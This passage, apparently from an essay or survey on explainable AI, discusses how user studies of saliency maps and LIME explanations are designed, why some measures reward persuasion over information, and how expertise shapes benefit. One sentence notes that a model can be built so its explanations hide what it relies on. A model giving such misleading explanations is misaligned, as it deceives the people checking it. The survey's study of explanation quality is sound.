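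Many user studies would not distinguish explanations that inform people from those that only persuade them. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether a map gave them enough information to understand a decision and whether it made them trust the classification. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), 43 people tried to name an object from the part of the picture a method had highlighted. Both are reasonable measures of how maps look to people, but LIME's explanation of the husky would do badly on either, because it rightly made students trust the classifier less and it highlighted snow, which doesn't help people identify a husky.

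Higher agreement between annotators is no better as a measure. DIME's annotators agreed more, but no one knew whether they were right. In a stronger test, people predict what the model will do, and the groups include one that sees no explanation and one that sees an uninformative explanation. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses a text study with the second kind of control. Participants judged whether a text was deceptive, using LIME's highlighted words, random highlights (the control) or similar examples. Across this and a second text task, the reanalysis found large differences in how much explanations could improve people's performance.

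The effect also depends on the reader. An August 2026 report in the trade publication HospiMedica, *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, describes a comparison of heatmaps, similar images and written explanations for skin diagnosis. In that comparison, the benefits and risks both varied with expertise. Wazzan, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of AI-Generated Visual Explanations on Decision-Making for Image Matching*, found that people who knew more about AI matched images better but engaged less with the explanations, which they used to verify a match.

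Even a careful reader can be misled on purpose, because someone can build a model so that its explanations hide what it relies on.

People nevertheless say they would give up some accuracy to get explanations. Kim and colleagues asked participants how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be before they preferred it to one with them. The average answer was 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points for high-risk uses such as self-driving cars.
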